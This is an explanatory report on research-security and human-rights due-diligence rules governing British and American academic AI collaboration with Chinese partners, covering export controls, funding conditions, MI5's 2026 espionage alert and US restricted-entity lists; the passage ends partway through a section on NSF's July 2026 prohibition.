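# Research security and human-rights due diligence rules for academic AI collaboration with China

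## What are research security and human-rights due diligence?

Research security means protecting research from theft, unwanted transfer, foreign interference and military or intelligence misuse. Human-rights due diligence means finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights that one's own or a partner's activity may cause. Universities have to consider both when they work with foreign partners, especially Chinese ones. Governments, funders and universities outside China now tell researchers which Chinese partners they may work with, on what subjects and after what checks. These rules are hard to apply to artificial intelligence because hospitals, armies and police forces use the same methods, and because Chinese researchers write so much of the literature.

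Research security and human-rights due diligence have different origins. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) links the spread of the phrase "research security" in American and European policy to governments' reaction to the rise of China and to the mobility of Chinese students and scholars. Policymakers use the phrase to cover dangers such as espionage, foreign interference and the loss of intellectual property. Human-rights due diligence comes from business, where the United Nations Guiding Principles of 2011 made it a responsibility of companies.

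They also differ in whom they protect. A research security officer checks whether a project could harm their own state's armed forces, economy or the independence of its universities. Someone doing human-rights due diligence checks whether it could harm people elsewhere, including citizens of the partner's country. A project can pass one test and fail the other, as in the two invented cases below.

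Suppose a British engineering department and a Chinese aerospace university want to write software that keeps a group of drones in formation when they lose their satellite signal. The drones will map forest fires, without watching people or collecting personal data, so a human-rights reviewer may find little to object to. But a security reviewer would probably stop the project, because the Chinese university's laboratory also designs guidance systems for a missile manufacturer, and missiles can lose their satellite signal too.

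Suppose a Canadian linguistics department and a civilian Chinese university build a speech recogniser for a minority language of western China. The partner has no military ties, the method is in textbooks, and the team will publish everything, so Canada loses nothing and a security reviewer would have no complaint. A human-rights reviewer would still object seriously, because the money for the recordings comes from a company that supplies the regional police, who could use the recogniser to search thousands of intercepted phone calls for a single word.

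British guidance includes a case similar to the second one. *To trust or not to trust?*, a guest article for the Engineering Professors' Council, describes a university that agreed to study facial recognition with an overseas university, which offered significant funding and two fellowships. Staff checked the partner's finances and the project's compliance with export law. A year later, a newspaper reported the partner's work with its country's military and police on surveillance and the repression of dissidents. Those links were already well publicised, but the staff's in-depth checks had not covered them.

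### Dual use, military-civil fusion and open publication

Both invented projects are dual use because they have civilian applications as well as military or security ones. American export lawyers often use the term more narrowly, for technology with civil and military applications. The drone software plainly meets that definition, but the speech recogniser may not. Under either definition, the term is a poor way to sort AI projects. General methods for recognising images or planning routes are almost inherently dual use, so a reviewer also has to consider who the partner is and what will happen to the results.

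Vetting a partner is harder in China because of military-civil fusion, the state policy of sharing technology and talent between civilian and military bodies. Coe notes in *UUKi and the British Council consolidate what we know about UK-China research* that, under this policy, technologies from civilian universities can serve military as well as economic development. A partner's civilian status is therefore a weaker assurance than in many other countries, though the policy does not mean that every Chinese laboratory works for the army.

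The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava, used freedom-of-information requests and secondary research to collect 1,518 records of ties between 85 British universities and Chinese entities. In CEIAS's *United Kingdom* (2025), 9.4% of the 1,108 records that concern Chinese universities involve institutions whose defence links the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) rates as "high" or "very high" risk. ASPI had rated the partners in only about a third of the collaborations, so the true share could be much larger. CEIAS also found at least 22 partnerships with state-owned defence conglomerates, some of which had appeared under subsidiaries' names.

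The older test is what will happen to the results. It rests on the idea of fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication. The idea took its present form in the Cold War. Washington had been arguing about restraints on scientific communication since 1976, when a Pentagon advisory board produced the Bucy report. In 1982 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

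President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". This excludes proprietary research, industrial development and product design. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work, the government must use classification, and the funding agency must decide whether to classify the work before making the award. If the research is not classified, nobody may restrict its conduct or reporting, except as US statutes provide.

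Publication is a practical dividing line for three reasons. Researchers can check in advance whether their contract leaves them free to publish. Banning them from telling a foreign colleague what will soon be in a journal achieves little. And a government that wants secrecy has to say so at the start, instead of objecting when the paper is finished. The directive also argues that American science draws its strength from the free exchange of ideas, and that national security depends on that strength.

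Scientists had fought for the policy and were pleased. A Physics Today editorial at the time, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone but warned that the real test would be how it worked in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was more suspicious and pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive's exception for statutes leaves room for export controls, which are based on statute.

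US export regulators adopted the same position. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) that technology arising from fundamental research is exempt from dual-use export controls if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. The second condition is easy to overlook. A sponsor's right to veto a paper can turn an exempt project into one that needs a licence.

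In March 2026, Mayer Brown described NSDD-189 as "still-current" but under pressure, since both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration treated the open research environment as needing protection from foreign exploitation. In August 2026, a White House science and technology strategy called for new ways to safeguard research, according to Graham's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

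Open publication addresses only the security question. It doesn't protect the speakers of the minority language in the second invented case, because the police can read published papers too.

### Five kinds of rule

The rules on working with China vary widely in force, and criminal law is the strongest. Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. It also requires people to register certain activities they carry out for foreign powers. Academics can face prosecution for much less than spying. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was set up to pursue economic espionage, but ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* notes that it focused mainly on academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties properly in federal grant applications.

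Export controls require researchers to get a licence before sending controlled technology abroad. The Department for Business and Trade issues these licences in Britain, and the Commerce Department issues them for dual-use technology in the United States. Under US rules, giving a foreign colleague access or training in the United States can also count as an export. Whether it needs a licence depends on the technology, the colleague's nationality and institution, and the intended use. Governments also keep restricted-party lists, which name organisations that face tighter limits. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation, and British law has allowed up to ten years in prison for deliberate evasion.

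Britain has two further permission systems, which the Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive universities, described in evidence to a parliamentary committee. The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers review and block a transfer of research that undermines national security. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, the Foreign Office vets some incoming researchers and students in science and engineering, and those who fail cannot take up their places.

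A funding condition binds only those who take the money. The funder enforces it, and the usual penalty for a breach is losing the grant. In the United States the penalty can be much larger. Mayer Brown warns universities about the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple its losses from those who obtain public money by false statements, and lets whistleblowers bring the case themselves. A funder can also threaten far more than a single project's funding. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 American institutions were cutting research links abroad because the Pentagon had told 30 universities to re-examine such links and had put all their federal money at stake. Funding conditions rank third in legal force, but they may matter more than criminal law to a university that depends on federal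 grants.

Universities can lawfully ignore official guidance and advice without penalty. In Britain, the main guidance is Trusted Research, which the country's protective-security and cyber-security authorities produced jointly. Universities can also get advice on particular projects from the Research Collaboration and Advice Team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If a university ignores either and the project goes wrong, its managers will have to explain why they ignored free, public advice. A funder can also at any time make following the guidance a condition of its grants.

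The last source of rules is a university's own policy, which it enforces on its staff, usually by refusing to sign a contract and in serious cases through discipline. This policy has the least legal weight but potentially the widest scope, because a university can turn down a partner for reasons that no statute mentions, including harm to people abroad.

### How much AI research involves China

The central figure for Britain comes from *The Chinese Research Landscape*, a report that the British Council and Universities UK International published in June 2025. According to the passage Coe quotes, collaborations with China made up 24% of the UK's total AI output in 2024, up from 16% in 2018. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK's AI research collaborations done with China* (2025) instead gave 24% as the share of the UK's AI *collaborations*, up from 18%. The difference is large because little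 more than half of British papers may have a foreign co-author, in which case a quarter of collaborations would be only about an eighth of all papers. The report's own wording is the safer guide, and by that measure collaboration with China is unusually common in AI. Across all fields, it accounted for around 10% of UK papers in 2021, according to King's College London's *The China question revisited* (2023).

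Newer data exist, but they don't include a Chinese share. *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports an analysis by the publisher Elsevier that counts 14,279 British AI papers in 2024. Shares from a single source are more reliable than totals combined from several, because there is no agreed definition of an AI paper. Elsevier puts Britain at 4.6% of world output, which implies about 310,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024, while the research-data company Digital Science counts 60,000 for the same year. Taking 24% of Elsevier's British count to estimate joint papers, which would give about 3,400, is therefore unreliable.

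China is the leading partner in AI research for the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, based on Digital Science figures in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025). American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in about a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

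The trend is less favourable to collaboration than these totals suggest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021. They describe the years since as a "strategic bifurcation". In ASPI's data, which cover 74 critical technologies and not only AI, joint US-Chinese research peaked in 2019 and joint British-Chinese research levelled off from 2021. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) measures the strength of each tie relative to chance and finds that Britain and Germany moved away from China and towards the United States between 2000 and 2021.

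A rising Chinese share of British AI papers can be consistent with that, because China's output has grown so fast that Chinese co-authors would appear on more of any country's papers. By Wagner's counts for all fields, China published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Some 82% of the 2025 papers had no foreign co-author, while Chinese co-authors appear on a large part of Britain's AI research. Britain therefore depends on the collaboration more than China does.

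## What does the UK expect of universities that work with Chinese partners?

Britain generally allows research with Chinese universities and leaves most decisions about it to its own universities. The government advises them, attaches conditions to public grants and keeps a few legal powers for the cases that worry it most. It also promotes some joint work. According to *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security, the government announced a policy in November 2025 of scientific cooperation with China in four fields: climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture. AI is not one of the four. Its omission doesn't ban AI research with Chinese partners, but universities that pursue it can't point to official encouragement and have to judge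 the risks themselves.

### Trusted Research

Most British universities start from Trusted Research, guidance that the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the National Cyber Security Centre publish together. NPSA, part of the domestic security service MI5, advises organisations on protecting their people, premises and information, while the National Cyber Security Centre advises them on protecting their networks. NPSA's *Communications Pack* dates the guidance to 2019, when NPSA was called the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. It first came out at the 2019 conference of Universities UK, the vice-chancellors' association, according to Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, NPSA's *Trusted Research* page still listed both agencies as publishers and described their aim as keeping sensitive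 research and intellectual property secure from "theft, misuse or exploitation".

Universities turn the guidance into questions for their staff. In *Trusted Research and Knowledge Exchange* (2025), Northeastern University London asks researchers whether a potential partner has connections to the military or government, especially in a country with different democratic and ethical standards. Researchers must also consider the partner country's level of freedom and legal system, whether the partnership could create a conflict of interest, and who employs or pays any visiting academic or student. Anyone who finds an answer worrying, or doesn't know it, must contact the research office.

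The same universities also direct staff to sources for checking partners. Queen Mary University of London's *Publicly available guidance for promoting compliance awareness* lists the US Entity List, the United Nations sanctions list, indices of corruption, freedom and the rule of law, and ASPI's tracker of Chinese universities with defence links. A freedom index gives every laboratory in China the same score, so researchers can use it to judge risks in the country but not to distinguish a missile laboratory from a botany laboratory. Only the Entity List, the sanctions list and the ASPI tracker name organisations, and a partner's absence from all three does little to show that it is safe to work with.

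NPSA also offers a checklist for academics. In the version on the *Trusted Research* page of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme on AI, the last step is for researchers to decide whether they are happy to proceed or need to escalate the decision within their department or university. The checklist has no passing score and doesn't require an official's approval. This keeps the process quick for harmless projects, but the researcher, who most wants the project to happen, is the first to judge its risk.

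Some security specialists doubt that this is enough. In RUSI's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* (2025), a guest commentary, Neil Ashdown points out that many universities have put their research security teams in departments that traditionally handle compliance. He fears that difficult judgements about cutting-edge science will be reduced to filling in forms. The commentary cites an analysis in which only a minority of academics saw research as under threat and most were largely satisfied with how they managed security and ethics themselves. The analysis interprets this as a sign that officials exaggerate the threat. Ashdown concludes instead that the government has failed to convince academics. The survey can't settle the matter, because academics' confidence doesn't show how much research foreign states have obtained.

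### From advice to a condition of funding

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, has backed the advice with conditions on its grants. It runs the seven research councils, Research England and the business funder Innovate UK, so few research universities can do without its money. In 2021 it changed its grant terms to require recipients to carry out appropriate due diligence on their collaborations, according to UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation*, and published principles explaining what it expected. The University of Northampton refers its staff to grant conditions RGC 2.6.1 and 2.6.2 and tells them their checks must be in line with the principles.

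Under UKRI's *Trusted Research and Innovation Principles*, a university should assess whether a partner is suitable, manage what information and knowledge it shares, and consider the legal and security consequences of commercialising the results. In an earlier version, UKRI applied the principles to existing grants as well as new ones and said that funded organisations should be able to "evidence the controls and measures" they had put in place. UKRI issued version 2.0 on 13 June 2025.

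UKRI's requirements differ from Trusted Research mainly in demanding evidence that a university has checked its partner. A university with a UKRI grant but no record of checking its partner may be in breach of the grant, even if the partner turns out to be harmless.

In April 2024, UKRI added two research security conditions to its grant terms and made explicit that grant holders must comply with export controls, the National Security and Investment Act and the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. A university that breaches these rules can therefore lose its grant as well as face legal penalties. UKRI also applies enhanced due diligence to any project it funds in the 17 areas of the economy that the National Security and Investment Act singles out, which include AI.

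A university that can't decide can ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT). The team belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but ministers have since reorganised, and by September 2026 a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was setting research policy (Salmon, 2026, *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities*). MI5 was still sending universities to RCAT at the end of that month.

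### What triggers each law

Different statutes would apply to different parts of the hypothetical drone project, in which British engineers and a Chinese aerospace university write formation-flying software.

Export control depends on what leaves the country and who will use it. The rules cover software and technology as well as goods, and the government keeps a consolidated list of military and dual-use items that need a licence. For academics, the usual risk is intangible technology transfer, which means sending controlled software or know-how by email, shared drive or video call. If the formation software is on the list, the engineers need a licence before they send the code to China. Since 2022, ministers have also been able to require a licence for unlisted technology by telling the exporter that it may be for the Chinese armed forces, police or intelligence services.

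British law exempts information that is already public and basic scientific research, meaning work to gain new knowledge without a specific practical aim. The research exemption is narrower than the American one for fundamental research, which also covers applied work. The drone engineers are building a practical tool, so planning to publish the code next year would not exempt them from needing a licence to send it this year.

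Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, international students and researchers coming to Britain need a certificate if their subject could contribute to advanced conventional military technology, weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them. Chinese nationals are not among the exempt nationalities. In a 2022 speech, MI5's director general said that the government had reformed the scheme and that more than 50 students with links to the People's Liberation Army had left the country. A doctoral student from the aerospace university would need a certificate to join the British team. If the student stayed in China and worked on the same software by video call, only export control would apply.

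The National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies when someone gains control of a company or of an asset, which can be a design, a dataset or a piece of software. Writing a paper together doesn't normally transfer control of an asset, but licensing the paper's software afterwards may. In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing, on the grounds that the technology had military as well as civilian uses.

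The Act also covers companies that academics set up to sell their inventions. When a member of Parliament asked about Chinese firms gaining influence over these companies, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied in March 2026 that the government would not hesitate to use its powers. Narayan also described Secure Innovation, a programme in which the security agencies advise young companies on due diligence and on screening their investors (Parallel Parliament, *Universities*, 2026).

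The National Security Act 2023 contains the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme. Its basic tier covers people who try to influence British politics at a foreign power's direction, which ordinary research doesn't involve. An enhanced tier lets ministers require registration of a much broader range of activities for named countries. When the scheme opened in July 2025, that tier covered Russia and Iran but not China.

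The criminal offences in the 2023 Act matter more to researchers. Section 3 makes it an offence to do something likely to materially help a foreign intelligence service, if the person knows or ought reasonably to know this. The help must concern activities in the UK, or activities abroad that harm the UK's safety or interests. Section 17 covers people who obtain a material benefit, such as money, from a foreign intelligence service. Neither section depends on a list of technologies, a visitor's nationality or a sale, and section 3 has no exemption for basic or published research. The drone project would fall outside both sections unless a foreign intelligence service was behind the partner or the money. In September 2026 MI5 said that such a service was behind a funder that more than 100 academics had already worked with.

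### The MI5 alert of 30 September 2026

MI5 published an "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also called the China Academy of General Technology in English. The institute is part of a state-owned conglomerate, according to Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026). MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and that its "primary purpose" was to fund academic research that directly improves the ministry's ability to spy. MI5 had never before independently published such an alert, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

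More than 100 academics with links to the UK had contributed to projects that the institute funded. MI5 named four topics: artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, covert communications systems and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object). The last two have obvious uses for an intelligence service. The AI work is harder to judge from the label alone, since it could be anything from breaking into networks to translating documents.

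Reports differ on how much the academics knew. Times Higher Education wrote that all of them had contributed "unknowingly". MI5 made the weaker claim that "in some cases" academics may not know that the institute is funding the Chinese project they have joined, as quoted in *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). MI5 also accepted that many institutions and academics would have dealt with the institute in good faith, without knowing of its ties to the ministry. So some academics may have known that the institute was the funder but not that it had these ties, while others may not have known it was involved.

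MI5 told institutions to "immediately review any ongoing or planned collaboration" with CGTRI (Jones, 2026, *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder*). It also said that academics working with any Chinese institution should establish the ultimate funding source to make sure CGTRI is not involved. For new collaborations, it told institutions to make full use of RCAT and Trusted Research and to consider taking their own legal advice. It said that anyone who continued with research ultimately funded by CGTRI should take independent legal advice, in particular on sections 3 and 17.

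MI5 had told universities to review their links with the company and had warned those who carried on. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, went further and wrote to every vice-chancellor to make sure they helped their staff to "end all arrangements with this company". A vice-chancellor who read both documents would have found it hard to justify keeping any link.

China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". It said it had made a formal protest and urged the British intelligence authorities to stop undermining educational exchange and research cooperation between the two countries. Intelligence agencies seldom publish the evidence behind such findings, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts. MI5's warning affects British universities' legal risk whether or not they believe it.

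### What an academic "ought reasonably to know"

Until that day, the government had usually raised such worries privately with university leaders and research managers. Wonkhe infers from the change that these warnings had not worked well enough. That may be right, but publication also has a legal effect that a private warning cannot have.

A British computer scientist might work with a Chinese university on steganography for two years and see CGTRI's name in the acknowledgements of their joint papers. To convict the scientist under section 3 without proving intent, a prosecutor would have to show that the work was likely to give material help to the Ministry of State Security, and that the scientist knew this or ought reasonably to have known it. *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'* (Stan, 2026) sets out this test.

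"Ought reasonably to know" is an objective standard, so the court would consider what a reasonable person in the scientist's position would have realised. The scientist can't avoid it simply by not asking questions. Before 30 September 2026, the scientist had a good argument that a reasonable academic could have read the institute's name and suspected nothing, because MI5 itself accepted that the institute's ties to the ministry had not been clear.

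That answer has been much weaker since 30 September. National newspapers have covered the connection, and the security minister has written to the scientist's vice-chancellor. Wonkhe concludes that anyone doing research with CGTRI's support can now be expected to know about its links to the ministry. The maximum sentence under section 3 is 14 years in prison.

Publication matters less for a second scientist, whose money arrived through a Chinese university without CGTRI's name attached. This scientist may know exactly what CGTRI is and still not know that it is the funder. But MI5 has advised academics to establish the ultimate funder, so a scientist who never asked will find it harder to call that ignorance reasonable. One who asked, received a false answer and kept a record of it is in a far better position. Wonkhe points out that Britain has no national database of international research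 collaborations and that overseas partners' funding is very hard to trace, so a court could hardly expect every inquiry to succeed.

Trusted Research and RCAT probably matter more as a result. A university that followed the guidance and consulted the team could use its records to show it had taken reasonable care.

Even with the alert, a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a particular project was likely to materially help Chinese intelligence. That would be easier for work on covert communications than for a general paper on machine learning. The alert also can't change what was reasonable in 2024 for academics who finished their work then.

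### Sheffield Hallam and what ministers promised

Trusted Research and the statutes mostly address technology and knowledge leaving Britain, but at Sheffield Hallam University, Chinese officials wanted to stop research. In April 2024, three of them threatened the university's employees and demanded that it halt a project, as Ashdown recounts in a RUSI commentary. The university also faced interference with its digital systems and apparent attempts to get into online meetings without permission.

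The BBC and the Guardian reported the case on 3 November 2025. Early that year, the university had told Laura Murphy to stop her research on the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China. It apologised and lifted the ban in October, after she threatened legal action.

Asking NPSA's questions about partners would not have prevented this, because Murphy had no Chinese research partner to vet. The danger came from the university's other interests in China. Protecting the university from foreign interference would also have served human rights, by protecting research into abuses.

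Later that November, Jarvis announced an action plan against espionage and political interference. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* presents the plan alongside a separate MI5 alert to Parliament about Chinese spying in Westminster. The plan promised legislation to update national security powers and a security briefing for vice-chancellors. At the briefing, in February 2026, the heads of MI5 and the National Cyber Security Centre told leaders from more than 70 universities about attempts to shape or censor research and teaching, and about the use of professional networking sites and money to cultivate academics.

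Ministers announced several measures with the briefing, according to UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*:

- £3 million for work against foreign interference in universities
- an Academic Interference Reporting Route, through which senior university leaders can report concerns directly to the government and the security services
- new guidance for staff and students
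- a consultation by the Department for Education on a new advisory service.

The reporting route would have let Sheffield Hallam's managers report the threats. It would have helped Murphy less, because it is for senior leaders and the university itself stopped the research. An academic in that position would have to turn to the Office for Students, which regulates English universities. Its director for free speech, Arif Ahmed, said at the time that suppressing research because a foreign government disapproves is unacceptable "in practically any circumstances".

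Ministers have been less willing to open universities' finances to inspection. Asked in Parliament that February whether the government would create a public register of the financial interests of universities and their staff, Baroness Smith of Malvern cited the £3 million, the reporting route and the regulator's existing powers to demand information, but did not commit to a register (Parallel Parliament, *Higher Education*, 2026). Section 9 of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 provides for the Office for Students to monitor overseas funding where it bears on free speech and academic freedom, but according to Wonkhe it was still not in force when MI5 issued its CGTRI alert. Neither a register nor this monitoring would reveal a funder whose identity the academics themselves did not know.

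The UK government has promised a national strategy for research security. In April 2024 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said he would consult on measures to protect universities from foreign states. The UK government's *Government to launch new consultation to protect UK universities from security threats* also announced a new tool, the Trusted Research Evaluation Framework, to help universities build secure collaborations. The government changed that summer, and by late 2025 the new one was preparing Britain's first Research Security Strategy, which Ashdown expected to include a larger RCAT. In a response to the government's 2026 plans for international education, Universities UK said it looked forward to seeing the strategy "later this year".

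The strategy was still "upcoming" on 25 September 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration*, 2026). In early November, MPs complained that the existing system "lacks agility and speed" (Times Higher Education, *UK response to research security threats 'lacks agility and speed'*, 2026). There was still no sign of the strategy in early December 2026, so universities were still working from the 2019 guidance, UKRI's conditions, the statutes and MI5's alert.

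## Which collaborations do US funders forbid or restrict?

Britain leaves most decisions about Chinese partners to its universities, while American funders increasingly make those decisions themselves. They first asked researchers to disclose foreign links, then began judging those links case by case, and are now moving to ban collaboration with any institution on a government list. Congress has already written such a ban into law for Pentagon grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, announced its own ban in July 2026 but had not brought it into force by early December. A bill introduced in May 2026 would apply such a ban to every federal agency.

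These measures all apply through federal funding, so an American professor who receives none can still write an open paper with a colleague at a listed Chinese university if export controls and sanctions permit it.

### From disclosure to case-by-case review

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021, six days before leaving office. It directs federal research funders to make applicants disclose their foreign jobs, grants and membership of talent-recruitment programmes. Any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research security programme. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and wrote detailed guidance for it.

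NSPM-33 is presidential policy, so it binds agencies directly and researchers only through the terms of their grants. It doesn't forbid collaboration with China. Its main aim is to make sure funders know about ties such as an applicant's second salary in Wuhan, so that they can decide whether those ties matter.

Congress went further in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which bars senior researchers from federal awards while they belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Roughly, this means a scheme linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that rewards researchers for things like handing over intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from their employer. NSF's *Important Notice* explains that the Act also requires universities with NSF grants to report each year any current support of $50,000 or more from a source associated with one of those countries.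 This reporting rule doesn't require them to return the money.

In an NSF proposal, the university certifies on the cover sheet that it complies with the rules on security training, talent programmes and Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centres. Senior researchers certify in both their biographical sketch and the statement of their other funding that they have completed the training and are not in a malign talent programme. These certifications apply only to the proposed project.

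In June 2024 NSF added a review called TRUST (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency). NSF staff check whether a proposal's senior researchers hold posts with parties on US restricted lists, whether they have failed to disclose anything, and whether the research has foreseeable national security uses. NSF began with quantum research and planned to extend the review to other sensitive technologies, including AI. The Pentagon introduced a comparable review for fundamental research in 2023. Its reviewers use a table that shows how much mitigation is required for an applicant's talent programmes, funding, patents and links to listed entities.

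Under both reviews, an applicant could fix a problem with a link to a listed Chinese university. A professor might resign a visiting post or keep a collaborator away from certain data, and the project would go ahead. This approach lets officials treat a botanist differently from a missile engineer at the same university, but it takes time and leaves much to the judgement of whoever handles the file.

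### What a listing does

The US government keeps many restricted-party lists. The University of California, San Francisco, warns its researchers that the lists rest on different laws, serve different purposes and have different legal effects. It also says that research funders may use the lists to add their own restrictions.

The best-known list is the Entity List, which names businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. Exporters need a licence to send them specified items, according to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote, according to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. In September 2025 the committee added the National Time Service Center of the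 Chinese Academy of Sciences, citing its attempts to acquire American items in support of China's military space activities.

That listing restricts what an American may send to the centre. It doesn't stop an American physicist from writing a paper with the centre's staff, because export rules exempt published information and most fundamental research. Other lists have quite different effects:

| List | Who keeps it | What a listing normally does |
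|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Exporters need a licence to send the party specified goods, software or technology |
| Military End User List | Commerce Department | Exporters need a licence for certain items that could serve a foreign military |
| Unverified List | Commerce Department | Exporters cannot use licence exceptions, because officials could not verify the party |
| Denied Persons List | Commerce Department | Nobody may join the party in a transaction that involves items under US export rules |
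| Specially Designated Nationals List | Treasury | Americans must freeze the party's assets and, with few exceptions, may not deal with it |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | The Pentagon limits its dealings with these "Chinese military companies" |
| Section 1286 list | Pentagon | Congress limits Pentagon funding for fundamental research with the institution |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List | Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force | Customs officers presume that the party's goods involve forced labour and bar their import |

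Silverado, a Washington think tank, groups the lists by purpose. It places the Section 1260H and Military End User lists among those concerned with Chinese industry's support for the People's Liberation Army. It places the Entity List, the Section 1286 list and the forced-labour list under broader foreign policy goals. A funder that combines all of them into one blacklist gives the same weight to findings that officials made for very different reasons.

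Some lists affect laboratories that have no Chinese partner. Michigan State University tells researchers with Pentagon funding to stop using equipment and services from companies on the Section 1260H list, including equipment they already own.

Screening results can also go out of date within months, because companies are added to and removed from the lists. The Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does contract research for drug makers, on the Section 1260H list in June 2026. The company sued, and in August a federal court in Washington issued a preliminary injunction. The Pentagon then removed the company in a notice of 10 November, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security and Export Controls*.

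### The Section 1286 list and defence money

Section 1286 of the fiscal 2019 defence act required the Pentagon to work with universities on protecting defence research from foreign influence. Congress later required the Pentagon to list foreign institutions of concern, and it first published the list in 2023. Grounds for listing include a history of improper technology transfer, intellectual property theft or espionage, and operating under the direction of a country's armed forces or intelligence services.

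The July 2026 version names about 130 institutions, which would be a small share of China's roughly 3,000 universities and colleges even if every institution named were Chinese. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the additions include some of China's most prominent universities, and cites experts who expect substantial harm to American research. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but the universities' prominence does matter, because joint papers come disproportionately from the strongest universities. Listing a few of those affects far more research than listing dozens of small military academies.

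The list began as a warning, but Congress has since restricted funding based on it. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), sections 226 and 238 of the fiscal 2025 defence act require the Pentagon to examine its research awards periodically for compliance with its own security policy, and prohibit it from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on the list. Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act extended this prohibition and continued a bar on funding where an individual receives support from a listed institution.

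The Pentagon is probably barred only from funding a joint project itself, not from funding other work at a university that takes part in one. AAU's summary could suggest the broader ban, but NSF later wrote a prohibition limited to awards made for the purpose of such collaboration and described it as aligned with the Pentagon's approach.

These provisions are statutes, so they fall under the statutory exception in NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that protects fundamental research. Congress has used that exception to restrict fundamental research without requiring secrecy. An American team can publish everything it finds and still lose its funding because of who it worked with.

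### The Pentagon's audit of 30 universities

In an August 2026 administrative order, the Pentagon demanded that 30 named universities re-examine their foreign research links or risk losing all their federal money. A university with a large medical school could therefore lose its health research funding because of an engineer's collaboration.

By October the exercise had produced more than 80 "termination-related" actions, or about three per university. These may include steps towards ending a link as well as links that have already ended. The count also doesn't show how large or active the projects were, so it doesn't measure the effect on science.

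Some of the actions involved partners that were not on any list. The Pentagon may have had unpublished information about them, or the universities may have decided that a lawful collaboration wasn't worth risking all their federal funding. Either way, a researcher whose partner passes every list check can still lose the project. Published lists are supposed to tell researchers in advance which collaborations are restricted, and the audit made them a less reliable guide for the universities involved.

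### NSF's letter of 8 July 2026

NSF adopted the Pentagon's approach in a Dear Colleague Letter (NSF 26-022), its usual form of notice to the research community. NSF reasons in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that mitigation is not sufficient for its projects involving the listed parties, because the government has already found that their behaviour warrants restrictions. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

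In the letter, NSF announces two prohibitions that it plans to add to its grant guidance. Under the first, NSF funds may not support a grant or contract to an organisation if the purpose is to conduct research in collaboration with a restricted entity or its employees.

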